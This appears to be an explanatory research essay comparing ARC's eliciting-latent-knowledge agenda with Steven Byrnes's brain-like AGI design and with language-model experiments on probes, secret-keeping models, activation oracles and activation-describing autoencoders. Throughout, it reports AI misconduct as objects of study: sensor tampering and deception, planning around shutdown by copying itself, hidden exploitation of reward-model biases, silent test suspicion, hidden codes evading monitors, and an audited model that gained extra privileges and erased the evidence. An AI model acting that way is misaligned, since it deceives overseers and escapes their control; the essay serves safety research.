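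David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher for a little more than a year, set out his doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), including one about false alarms. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny machines to steal a diamond and the AI destroys them with a swarm of its own. It is unclear whether the diamond has then stayed put for the usual reason, and Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any detector could accept that plan and still reject tampering. He also points out that an AI which behaves well in training only to gain power later could be said to act for its usual reason when it acts against its owners. His broader complaint is that nobody knows what the algorithm would look like. Experiments offer limited reassurance, since the detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* worked well on some tasks but not on all.

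### Where ARC's work stands

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a narrower goal, which *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a neural network's outputs. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behavior by running it on random inputs. ARC wants to estimate it from the weights instead. It conjectures that for any network architecture, some estimator of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks with that architecture. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

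The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such estimates mechanistic, which means roughly that they never assume unseen behaviour is like behaviour already seen. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's account of the agenda, illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Someone who samples checks m numbers and assumes the rest have the same share. A mechanistic estimate starts from a presumption of one half and is corrected only for the m numbers checked. The difference matters for safety because a deceptive network might behave well on every input that anyone tries.

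In the same account, researchers would watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms, use the record to estimate how often the network would cause a catastrophe, and train the network to lower that estimate. Inspecting only the finished network might not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs.

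Detecting abnormal reasons is now an optional part of this plan. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher writes that it is "mostly on the back burner", that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot begin to explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Progress on estimation has been more concrete. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that passes an approximate probability distribution through a network, layer by layer. The algorithm clearly beats sampling when the layers are wide, and ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on it. However, these are simple networks with random weights, and they have no latent knowledge to elicit because they have not been trained.

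## The same parts in a brain-like agent

ARC designed its methods for an agent whose planner and world model are separate pieces of software. In the brain-like AGI that Steven Byrnes describes, a single learned system models the world and comes up with plans, while a much simpler hand-written system determines which plans the agent keeps. Byrnes bases the design on his theory of motivation in the brain, which he published in 2022 and revised throughout in 2026.

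Nobody has built such an AGI, and neuroscientists don't agree on the theory that the cortex produces nothing useful at first and has to learn from scratch. *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, among the people who would probably disagree with it. The comparison with ARC's agent doesn't depend on whether the theory is right about the brain, because engineers could build a machine with this design either way.

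### How the agent decides

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume, includes the cortex, and builds the world model. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits. It contains reflexes, such as a mouse's flight from an expanding dark shape overhead, and innate drives, such as hunger. It also supplies the reward from which the learning subsystem learns what to pursue.

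Connecting the two is difficult. The genome can make sweet food rewarding because the brainstem has its own taste circuits. It can't do the same for getting out of debt, because no gene can specify which neurons will represent debt. The brain therefore has a version of ARC's problem, in which a fixed circuit has to respond to the contents of a learned model whose variables are unlabeled.

Byrnes thinks the brain solves this with thought assessors, which are small learned readouts. Each one takes in the variables that are active in the world model and predicts one signal in the steering subsystem, such as salivation, a stress hormone or goosebumps. One of them predicts valence, an overall score for how good or bad the current thought is. A human brain might have hundreds or thousands of assessors. A decision then takes five steps:

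1. The thought generator, which is roughly the cortex, produces a thought. This can be a memory, a perception or a plan, as long as it is consistent with the world model and with what the senses are reporting.
2. The thought assessors read the thought, and each outputs its prediction. Byrnes calls the full set of predictions a scorecard.
3. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, hunger and so on, and computes the actual valence.
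4. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can move muscles or lead to further thoughts. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the generator produces another.
5. The steering subsystem sends back the signals that the assessors should have predicted, and the assessors adjust.

Byrnes illustrates the last step with a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake. When he first raised the fork, his assessors predicted a mild reaction. His brainstem then detected the taste and produced a strong reaction. The correction linked that strong reaction to whatever was active in his world model at the time, which was the concept of eating this cake. Two years later, the idea of ordering another slice had positive valence even though no cake was present.

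For most of the time before a plan produces its result, the steering subsystem has no evidence about how the plan is going. Suppose someone who feels cold goes upstairs for a sweater. Nothing pleasant happens on the stairs, so the steering subsystem uses the assessor's estimate as the actual valence, and the person keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, the steering subsystem detects the warmth and overrides the estimate. The assessor learns from these overrides and from its own later estimates, which usually draw on more information than the earlier ones.

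In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the steering subsystem as ordinary code, including the reward function. They would also choose what the thought assessors predict, because an AGI doesn't need some of the predictions a human brain makes, such as when to salivate. The world model would still be an enormous learned structure without labels.

### Which part matches which

Byrnes points to ELK as related reading on whether anyone could prove what the variables in such a world model mean. He does not compare the parts of his agent with those in ARC's design, so the correspondence here is inferred from the two designs.

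| SmartVault | Brain-like AGI |
| --- | --- |
| World model | World model inside the thought generator |
| Latent state | Variables active in the current thought |
| Candidate action sequence | A thought about doing something |
| Learned model of human ratings | Thought assessor for valence, subject to override |
| Planner | Repeated generating, keeping and discarding of thoughts |
| Reporter | Thought assessor whose output goes only to the programmers |
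| People who label the clips | Steering subsystem, or people who supply its signals |

Of the parts in ARC's setup, the reporter has the closest counterpart in a brain-like agent. Byrnes proposes adding some 30,000 thought assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, each predicting whether the current thought relates to that word. Their outputs would only help the programmers monitor the agent and would not affect it. Like ARC's reporter, each assessor is a learned readout that turns latent variables into something a person can understand. But ARC's reporter takes a question as input, while a thought assessor gives a number in answer to one fixed question. Byrnes calls the result "ersatz interpretability", an inferior substitute for understanding the model.

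Byrnes says it's not impossible that ten million assessors would add only 1% to the agent's compute, though he doesn't know. Christiano and colleagues also want a reporter to add little compute.

Like the people who label ARC's clips, the steering subsystem has limited sensors. An assessor for sweetness learns from the tongue, which responds to artificial sweetener much as it does to sugar. After enough diet drinks, the assessor will predict sweetness even for a drink that the person knows has no sugar in it. The assessor is working correctly, because it was trained to predict the taste signal, not the presence of sugar. If people supply the training signal instead, the assessor learns to predict what those people would say.

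### A reporter trained on videos

Byrnes has suggested a way to build an assessor for "human flourishing", though he called the method lousy, with a more than zero chance of working. The AGI watches many YouTube videos. People mark, second by second, the moments that show human flourishing or in which someone says the phrase, and these marks are used to train the assessor. The programmers then deploy the AGI and reward it in proportion to how strongly each of its thoughts activates the assessor.

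In ARC's notation, let z_t be the AGI's latent state as it watches second t of a video, and let A be the assessor. Training lowers

assessor loss = ℓ( label_t, A(z_t) ).

This is the reporter's training loss with only one question, so it has the same two solutions. A direct translator would respond to what the world model represents about how well people's lives are going, while a human simulator would respond to what a viewer would conclude.

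Consider a promotional film about a care home, in which the residents smile and sing. The AGI has read an inspection report which found that the staff sedate them, and the labeller hasn't. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that labellers mark only scenes that seem to show flourishing and ignore the phrase. Three possible assessors then give these outputs:

| Scene | Direct translator | Phrase detector | Human simulator | Label |
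| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friends celebrate a recovery | High | Low | High | High |
| A driver argues over a parking fine | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| A bored lecturer reads out "human flourishing" | Low | High | Low | Low |
| The care-home film | Low | Low | High | High, wrongly |

Ordinary scenes are enough to rule out the phrase detector. The human simulator matches every label, including the wrong one, while the direct translator incurs a loss on that label. Removing films like the last one only makes the two fit the labels equally well again.

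A penalty on complexity may help even less here than in the SmartVault, because a human simulator may not need its own model of how people think. An AGI that has learned about people from videos probably already has a variable in its world model like "viewers would think these people are happy". A very small assessor could read that variable as easily as the one for flourishing, so a penalty on the assessor's size would not favour either one.

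In Byrnes's account of learning in the brain, the order of learning could break the tie. Once an assessor predicts its signal accurately, no error remains to change it, so the first adequate solution tends to stay even if another would do equally well. Byrnes suggests this is related to blocking, an effect in animal learning in which an established cue prevents a second cue from acquiring much significance. An agent that formed a concept of flourishing before it learned how viewers judge videos might end up with the direct translator. Researchers could test this in small networks by varying the order of the training data.

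The brain may also restrict which signals each assessor receives. Rats easily learn to associate a taste with nausea and a sound with an electric shock, but they don't easily associate a taste with a shock or a sound with nausea. Byrnes suggests that the nausea assessor might receive taste signals but not sights or sounds. A designer could similarly disconnect the flourishing assessor from the part of the network that processes speech, which would hinder a phrase detector. A human simulator would be much harder to block this way, because the agent's knowledge of what viewers would think is probably mixed in with everything else it knows about people.

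A reader of the series objected that once the AGI became more intelligent, nobody would be able to tell whether its assessor was generalising wrongly. Byrnes agreed, and he sees the reliability of such readouts in a very powerful AGI as essentially the same problem as inner alignment, which is whether the agent's learned values match its reward function.

### The plan for mediocre alignment

If someone published a working algorithm for dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow, Byrnes would propose roughly what he calls a plan for mediocre alignment. The plan is to find a concept of flourishing that the AGI has already formed and make the AGI value that concept, rather than train an assessor on people's judgements.

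He introduces the idea with someone who hears the person they most admire say that the moon is wonderful. Thoughts that involve the moon now have high valence, so the new enthusiast collects moon-themed cards, wants to become an astronaut, and strongly opposes any villain who plans to blow the moon up. In the simple model behind this story, the valence of a thought is a weighted sum over the concepts that make it up:

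V(thought) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the valence of concept i and wᵢ is how strongly the thought involves it. Changing one v therefore changes the appeal of every plan that involves the concept. For an AGI, the plan goes like this:

1. Train the AGI as though only its abilities mattered, until it understands what people mean by "human flourishing". Stop before it is both able and willing to undermine its programmers. Isolating it, or letting it learn only by passive prediction at first, might make that window longer.
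2. Play it videos and record which internal variables become active when someone says "human flourishing".
3. Investigate the candidate concept by finding out when else it is active and what it connects to.
4. Edit the value function to give the concept a very high valence, and perhaps set all the others to zero.
5. Let the AGI relearn the value of useful habits. An agent that sees no value in charging its batteries will not get far, so steps that lead to flourishing have to acquire some valence of their own. Byrnes hopes that it stays below the valence of flourishing itself.
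6. Let the AGI act, and hope for the best. Nothing in the plan controls how its concept of flourishing develops after that.

Byrnes concedes that the active variables in step 2 might represent someone *saying* "human flourishing", or someone saying it in a YouTube video. He relies on the checks in step 3 to catch this. It is also important that the AGI treats the real world as real and the videos as not real, which he thinks might require some training in a robot body.

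Suppose step 2 mistakenly picks out the spoken phrase, and step 4 gives it a valence of 100 and everything else zero. A plan to build hospitals might involve the phrase with a weight of 0.01, for a total valence of 1. A plan to fill the world with loudspeakers repeating the phrase might involve it with a weight of 0.9, for a total valence of 90.

That mistake should be easy to find. The programmers could show the AGI silent footage of people doing well and footage of miserable people discussing human flourishing, and see which activates the concept. Telling flourishing from what people would judge to be flourishing would be much harder. For that, the programmers need scenes like the care-home film, where both they and the AGI know something an ordinary viewer doesn't. ARC's objection to relying on better labels also applies here, since the AGI may understand kinds of false happiness that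 no programmer has thought of.

Still, the plan has an advantage over the labelled videos. The world model learned its concepts by predicting what happens, which sometimes requires distinguishing happy people from people who are pretending to be happy, and the resulting concept was never penalised for disagreeing with a labeller. If step 2 finds that concept and step 3 confirms it, the programmers have something close to a direct translator for one concept, without having to make training favour a direct translator over the human simulator.

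Choosing the wrong concept would also do more damage than a wrong reporter. A reporter in the SmartVault that is a human simulator fails to warn about a bad plan. In Byrnes's agent, the wrong concept would become the goal, and the agent would look for plans that activate it as strongly as possible. Byrnes thinks even the right concept is a loose bundle of associations, so optimizing for it this strongly could have strange results. One of his examples is an AGI that replaces humanity with an endless modified game of *The Sims*. He wavers on whether his plan would turn out well, and says only that he has no strong reason to believe it would fail.

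### Plans as thoughts

ARC's planner can feed any action sequence into the world model and get a prediction. A brain-like agent has no separate input for action sequences. Considering a trip to the café means activating a pattern across most of the cortex, and considering a trip to the gym requires a different pattern in many of the same neurons. Byrnes concludes that the agent compares the two plans by thinking of one and then the other. He cites hippocampal recordings suggesting that rats at a fork in a maze imagine each route in turn.

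In the SmartVault, z has to contain enough to reconstruct the footage, so it must reflect any tampering that affects the footage. A thought has no such requirement and can leave out parts of a situation. An agent working out how to reassure the vault's owner might be thinking only about the owner's reaction, while its knowledge that the diamond is gone is stored in its connections but not in use. An accurate assessor for "the diamond is missing" could then give a low reading, because that fact is not part of the thought.

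Overseers could try to bring the fact to mind by showing the agent a picture of the diamond or asking about it. But valence affects which thoughts last and what the agent goes on to study. The SmartVault's world model learns from whatever clips its trainers provide, whereas a brain-like agent can seek out some subjects and avoid others. Byrnes expects it to need an innate curiosity drive, at least early on. Its freedom is limited, since it can't make itself see a cat on an empty desk, but people do a good deal of motivated reasoning within the same limits, and an AGI might too.

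Rewarding the agent according to its thought assessors makes the problem harder. If the programmers give negative valence to every thought that an assessor classifies as deceptive, the agent might stop planning to deceive people, or it might drift towards deceptive thoughts that the assessor fails to recognise. Byrnes describes the thought generator and the assessors as partly working against each other, because they learn from different signals. For example, a person can bring on tears by imagining kittens shivering in cold rain. An assessor used only to inform the programmers puts no such pressure on the agent's thinking, so its readings are better evidence. ARC's reporter is in between, since overseers would use it to reject plans but would not retrain the world model to get favourable reports from it.

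### What the planner scores

The SmartVault's planner maximises a learned estimate of how people would rate the footage. Byrnes's agent maximises a learned estimate of the valence of the thought itself. This difference affects when tampering is attractive to the agent.

If the agent values the diamond being in the vault, the thought "the diamond is gone, but the camera still shows it" has low valence, so the agent has no reason to act on it. Byrnes gives a similar argument about the moon enthusiast, who would not want to be tricked into believing the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. People who evaluate plans by their present values reject plans to deceive themselves about those values.

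But the agent first has to acquire the right value. Byrnes's *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) considers a button that a person presses whenever the AGI does what that person intended. The AGI could learn to value the button being pressed, and might torture people until they press it. The person is the sensor in this example, so coercing them is a form of sensor tampering. The same chapter calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible behaviour or the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes believes that all such reward functions lead to badly misaligned AGI. Ratings of camera footage would be behaviorist. A reward that draws on thought assessors would not, although he expects many such schemes to fail too.

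A thought assessor can also be wrong about something the world model represents correctly. Byrnes has never taken cocaine, but from reading about it he is confident that it would produce intense feelings. Yet imagining taking it leaves him more or less indifferent. Assessors learn mainly from direct experience of the signal they predict, so reading about cocaine has barely changed his. An assessor in this state has not learned the connection, and its output reflects only past signals, so it is neither a direct translator nor a human simulator.

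Existing robot planners combine features of both designs. The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* takes actions as a separate input, like ARC's agent, but scores latent states, like Byrnes's. So ARC's kind of agent already exists in a modest form, though only for short plans.

In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, longer plans still failed with a perfect simulator, so the planner probably also needs a better way to judge partial progress. Learned valence is meant to provide one. In textbook methods, credit for a good result moves back one time step per attempt, so with steps of 0.3 seconds, learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would take about ten million holidays. According to Byrnes, people avoid this because some concepts stay active over time. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active from the bus ride to the restaurant through the first bite, so one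 lunch can be enough to make the bus ride appealing. If engineers find a way to build this in, planners will be able to pursue much longer plans, including long deceptions.

### Speech and motives

A reporter's answer is the output of a function trained to fit labels, not an action chosen as part of a plan. A brain-like agent says something because the thought of saying it had positive valence, which is also why it might open a door or move money. It could know that the diamond is gone, understand the question, and still say that all is well because it expects that answer to keep the owner calm.

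There are therefore two ways to find out what such an agent knows. One is to read its thought assessors, which is close to what ARC proposed. The other is to make the agent want to tell the truth. Friedl (2026) takes the second approach, defining ELK as the problem of training an agent to report its beliefs honestly. It formalises the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, environment and goals affect one another. This definition suits a brain-like agent well, and it makes ELK a problem about motivation.

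Byrnes doubts that labelled videos could instil honesty in an AGI. They might teach it to recognise one person deceiving another and to dislike it, but the programmers want the AGI to dislike deceiving people itself. An AGI that merely disliked deception in general might decide to do something drastic about human beings. He calls this the first-person problem.

The alternative is to let the AGI act and label what it does. Byrnes finds this frightening, partly because the actions may be dangerous and partly because the labels can't distinguish "the AGI said something dishonest" from "the AGI got caught saying something dishonest". The second problem is the same as the human simulator problem, since the labels record what people noticed. It is also one reason he chooses flourishing over helpfulness in the mediocre plan. To find the variables for "I am being helpful", the programmers would have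 to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, but an insincere AGI may look the same from the outside.

His main concern is what the agent wants. *The technical alignment problem* defines the task as building an AGI with the motivations its designers intended. Knowledge alone doesn't achieve this. The chapter borrows a thought experiment from Scott Alexander in which aliens prove that they created humanity and intended people to eat their own children. People would understand the intention and still refuse to adopt it. Similarly, an AGI could truthfully report everything it knows while pursuing something terrible.

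Truthful reports would still help with a danger that Byrnes describes. Researchers today correct a badly behaved agent by switching it off, changing its reward function or training environment, and trying again. *new version of intro to brain like agi safety* predicts that this will stop working once an agent can plan around it, for instance by hiding its intentions while it copies itself elsewhere. If a reporter revealed that a plan was meant to keep the programmers from switching the agent off, they would have a chance to intervene in time.

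Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability to provide this. Some of what a brain-like AGI learns may be as hard to put into words as the habits of a charismatic salesperson, and its world model would have millions of entries to examine. A working reporter would address part of that objection, because it would examine the world model automatically and, in ARC's narrow version of the problem, it only has to answer plain questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Byrnes's other objections would remain: the AGI keeps learning as it runs, and a firm that pauses its AGI for inspection may lose to one that doesn't. He would rather have more people work on what to put in the reward function. In 2026 he added that work to his list of recommended research programmes, with a priority of four stars out of five, or five if it is aimed directly at alignment.

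## The same problem in language models, and which system fits it better

ARC meant the problem to apply beyond planners. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say they used a generative model, which learns to produce data such as video, because it is "the cleanest and simplest case". They say the problem carries over almost word for word to any system that has learned by gradient descent and acquired knowledge that lowers its training loss. Their example is a model-free reinforcement learning agent, which learns from reward which actions to take without learning to predict their results.

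Their formal statement is equally general. It begins with any architecture M_θ and any loss ℒ(M_θ), which could measure how well the system predicts video, matches human labels or succeeds at a task. The definition requires neither a camera nor a planner, so it covers a language model, which learns to predict text, if the model has knowledge that its answers leave out.

### When the data are people's words

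A language model begins by learning to lower

loss(θ) = −log p_θ(next token | text so far),

where a token is a word or part of one. People wrote most of the text. In the SmartVault, human judgements train the reporter and the model that scores predicted footage, but not the world model, which learns from the footage itself. For a language model, what a person would say next is the thing to predict. If most people who write about a question get it wrong, the wrong answer lowers the loss. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes this point on its ELK project page. Developers later train the network on human ratings to turn it into an assistant, but raters can only reward what looks right to them.

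The network may still represent more than opinions. For example, the record of a chess game might include live comments from spectators who think White is winning when Black has a forced mate. To predict the whole record well, the network has to represent both the spectators' mistaken belief, which affects their comments, and the mate, which affects the next moves and the result. A reporter could read off either one. A penalty on the reporter's complexity would then do little to exclude the human simulator, as with the brain-like AGI that had learned about people from videos.

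Unlike the agent in ARC's setup, a language model also has no separate planner. The network only gives probabilities for the next token, and a simple sampling program picks one and adds it to the text. The model also answers questions in words already, so it is tempting to treat those answers as the reporter's.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to make what the model says more truthful. It trains the model under oversight of varying quality and tells it how good the oversight is, so that in deployment the model can answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. ARC's objection to better labels seems to apply, since the model might extrapolate to what a very well-informed human would say rather than to everything it represents as true.

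Most of the experiments read the network's activations instead. These are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token, and they correspond to the latent state z.

### Probes for truth

In 2022 Burns, Ye and colleagues looked for a language model's knowledge without using any labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Without labels, there are no human mistakes to copy. They wrote each yes-or-no question in two versions, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no", and collected the activations for both. They normalised the two groups separately, so that the ending itself would give nothing away. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability p, to lower

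loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term makes the probabilities of the two versions add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering one half every time. The hope was that few features of the activations other than truth would be consistent in this way. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes were on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and they stayed accurate when a prompt led the models to answer wrongly.

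Farquhar, Varma and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, which proves that this loss cannot distinguish truth from other features. Let f be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question contains the word "banana". For a probe with p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f, the first term of the loss is (f − f)² and the second is min(f, 1 − f)², so both are zero. In one experiment, the researchers added one of two random words to each film review, and the probes learned to distinguish the two words instead of good and bad reviews. In another, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes' outputs tended to match her opinion.

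A probe that reports Alice's opinion is a small human simulator. Dropping the labels removed human error from the data, but different reporters could still fit the data equally well, which is the problem ARC described.

### Planted errors and tampered measurements

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues went back to using labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, also from 2023. They fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name Bob and to answer correctly when it contained Alice. They then trained probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts. Because Alice is always right, a probe for what is true and a probe for what the named person would say would fit the training data equally well.

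The probes mostly picked up the truth. The researchers scored them by AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates true statements from false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in this score between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. This is some of the best evidence for ARC's hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will generalise honestly. But Bob's mistakes follow simple rules, and the fine-tuning added them to a model that already had the right answers. A common false belief that appears throughout the training text might be much harder to separate from the truth.

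*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* is closer to the SmartVault. One of its four datasets recreates the vault in text, and the model has to predict whether three sensors will report that the diamond is present. The difficult cases are those with three positive readings, because either the diamond is there or the sensors have been tampered with. Cases with mixed readings are useful because they provide examples of partly successful tampering that nobody has to label. The detectors beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance. The model in these experiments predicts measurements and takes no actions, so the setup has the SmartVault's world model and sensors but not its planner.

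### Models that keep secrets

More recent experiments train a model to conceal something and then try to get it out. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- The Taboo models give hints about a secret word but never say it. The word does not appear in their training data, so they have to infer it.
- The gender models give advice that fits a user of one gender, while denying that they know the user's gender.
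- The side-constraint model follows an extra instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding of text, and never reveals what the instruction was.

A smaller language model acted as auditor and guessed the secret, with or without a tool. The best tools relied on the model's text output rather than its activations. One, prefilling, writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another has the model write the user's next message, on the theory that only the assistant has learned to keep the secret. With these tools, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and side-constraint models, even on prompts that the models would otherwise refuse. Almost none of the tools worked on the Taboo models under the same conditions.

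Methods that read activations helped too, but less. One, the logit lens, shows what words the model would output if it stopped at a middle layer. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, in which case the secret may be missing from the activations. The same problem arises with a brain-like agent, because a fact can be stored in its connections without being part of its current thought.

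Tests like these can easily overstate how well the tools work. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models without any unrelated conversations. This made the secrets unrealistically prominent in the activations, so the activation-reading methods looked much better on the Taboo models than they should have. The final version uses ten times as many unrelated samples as samples that introduce the secret.

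It is also unclear how closely secrets planted by a single round of fine-tuning resemble those a model might acquire in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) instead studies models that already censor some of their knowledge.

### Activation oracles

The closest thing to ARC's reporter that anyone has built is probably the activation oracle of Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. It is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It takes in that model's activations along with a question and answers in words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) writes the oracle as a distribution over answers y,

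O(y | q, H(x)),

where q is the question and H(x) stands for the activations that the text x produces. This has the same form as ARC's R(question, z).

An oracle learns from about a million examples. Some ask about the instructions a chatbot received, others ask yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest ask for the words just before or after the point the activations came from. The researchers know the right answers because they have the text.

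A version of ARC's tie arises here between two strategies an oracle could use. It could answer from what the model has worked out, or it could use the activations only to reconstruct the text and then answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call the second strategy text inversion. It closely resembles the human simulator, which uses z only to recover the footage.

A test can tell the two apart only if the answer is missing from the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then took activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, the oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy with no oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, reached 35%. So the oracles were not relying on text inversion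 alone. But the open models got more than 80% of such questions right when asked directly, so an oracle is a poor substitute for asking the model if it will answer.

On the secret-keeping models, the oracle identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. It identified the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

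A user who doesn't already know the answer has trouble knowing when to believe an oracle, because the oracle learns to answer whether or not it has good grounds. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes tests in which an oracle was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55) at telling which of two answers the model was about to give.

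An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it read anything from the activations. The same post describes tests on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. The oracle came from the same model family, so it could already supply the censored facts, and it did so more readily when it received no activations.

### Explanations checked by reconstruction

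*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks together without questions or labelled answers. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a written description. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of h from the description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The trained pairs account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

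Entrants to ARC's 2022 prize had proposed a very similar method, rewarding a reporter for helping a second AI guess the world model's activations. ARC objected that the reporter could hide a code in its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

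That is good evidence against a code in the wording, but a code can also consist of false statements. If the reconstructor has learned what a particular false statement stands for, it can still use that statement after translation into French. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found codes of this kind in an artificial setting where the truth was known. Its pairs consistently came to depend on false statements, and two natural changes to the training failed to fix this.

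Descriptions from the Anthropic verbalisers contain many false details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable, and so are claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens.

Even so, the method can find things that nobody thought to ask about. The researchers tested it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of the reward models that grade AI answers. Further training had taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent with access to the verbaliser could trace the model's behaviour to reward-model biases without seeing any of the training data. The choice of layer mattered, since verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them.

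They also used descriptions to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts on ten of sixteen evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced a suspicion. Nobody can observe the model's actual belief, so the researchers checked whether making the evaluations more realistic lowered the share of flagged transcripts. The share fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences could be noise.

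*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models trained to conceal a word and found that the descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. For the same text, the descriptions stated different words depending on which secret the model had, and text inversion cannot explain that difference.

### The most direct test so far

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked whether such descriptions contain knowledge that a model cannot report. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judge the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model received either the text or descriptions of its own activations at a few points in that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 phrasings of the question that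 they tried.

The activations contained clues that Qwen did not use in its ordinary answers. It is less clear whether Qwen "knew" the answers in ARC's sense. The verbaliser may have learned to draw conclusions from the activations that Qwen itself never draws, because before the main training it learned to imitate notes by a stronger model, which had read each text and listed the features most useful for predicting what came next. ARC's conditions also require that the feature help cause the model's good predictions, which this experiment does not test. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the same questions reveal little latent knowledge in a stronger model.

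Explaining why a model did something is harder. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions show that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in training and then leveled off, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would otherwise have done.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests the same ability on a wider range of behaviour. It edits a prompt, measures how often the behaviour then occurs, and grades predictions of the edit's effect against the result. According to Bazzani and Mossing, methods that read activations did no better on this test than reading the transcript.

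More training is not always better either. Scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 rounds, but some then fell while the reconstructions kept getting more accurate. Rewarding true statements throughout training made the descriptions vague, but rewarding them only in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate and kept most of the detail.

### Comparing the two systems

A brain-like AGI is closer than a language model to the agent that ARC described, because it would search over predicted outcomes using a world model whose concepts might be unlike ours. Language models are better for studying the human simulator, and researchers can already experiment on them.

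| Criterion | Brain-like AGI | Language model | Closer to ARC's agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separable world model | Separate from the scoring of plans, but not from producing them | The same weights predict and act | Brain-like AGI |
| Sensors open to tampering | Yes | Only if it has tools | Tie, for a model with tools |
| Search over predicted outcomes | Central to the design | Partial | Brain-like AGI |
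| Concepts from human text | Perhaps some | Most of them | Brain-like AGI |
| Reporter distinct from speech | Possible on paper | Several exist | Language model |

The advantage on the first criterion is small. Byrnes's thought generator both models the world and produces plans, so it is not purely a predictor like the one in ARC's example. A language model trained only to predict text is arguably a purer world model, although it models documents and not the results of its own actions. Training it to be an assistant or an agent then changes the same weights that make the predictions, and after that no one can identify separate parts of the network for predicting outcomes and choosing actions.

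Whether a language model can tamper with anything like a sensor depends largely on its task. A chatbot can mislead the person who rates its answers but has no camera to interfere with, while an agent that runs code can alter files, logs and test results. Bazzani and Mossing describe an audit of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, which devised an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

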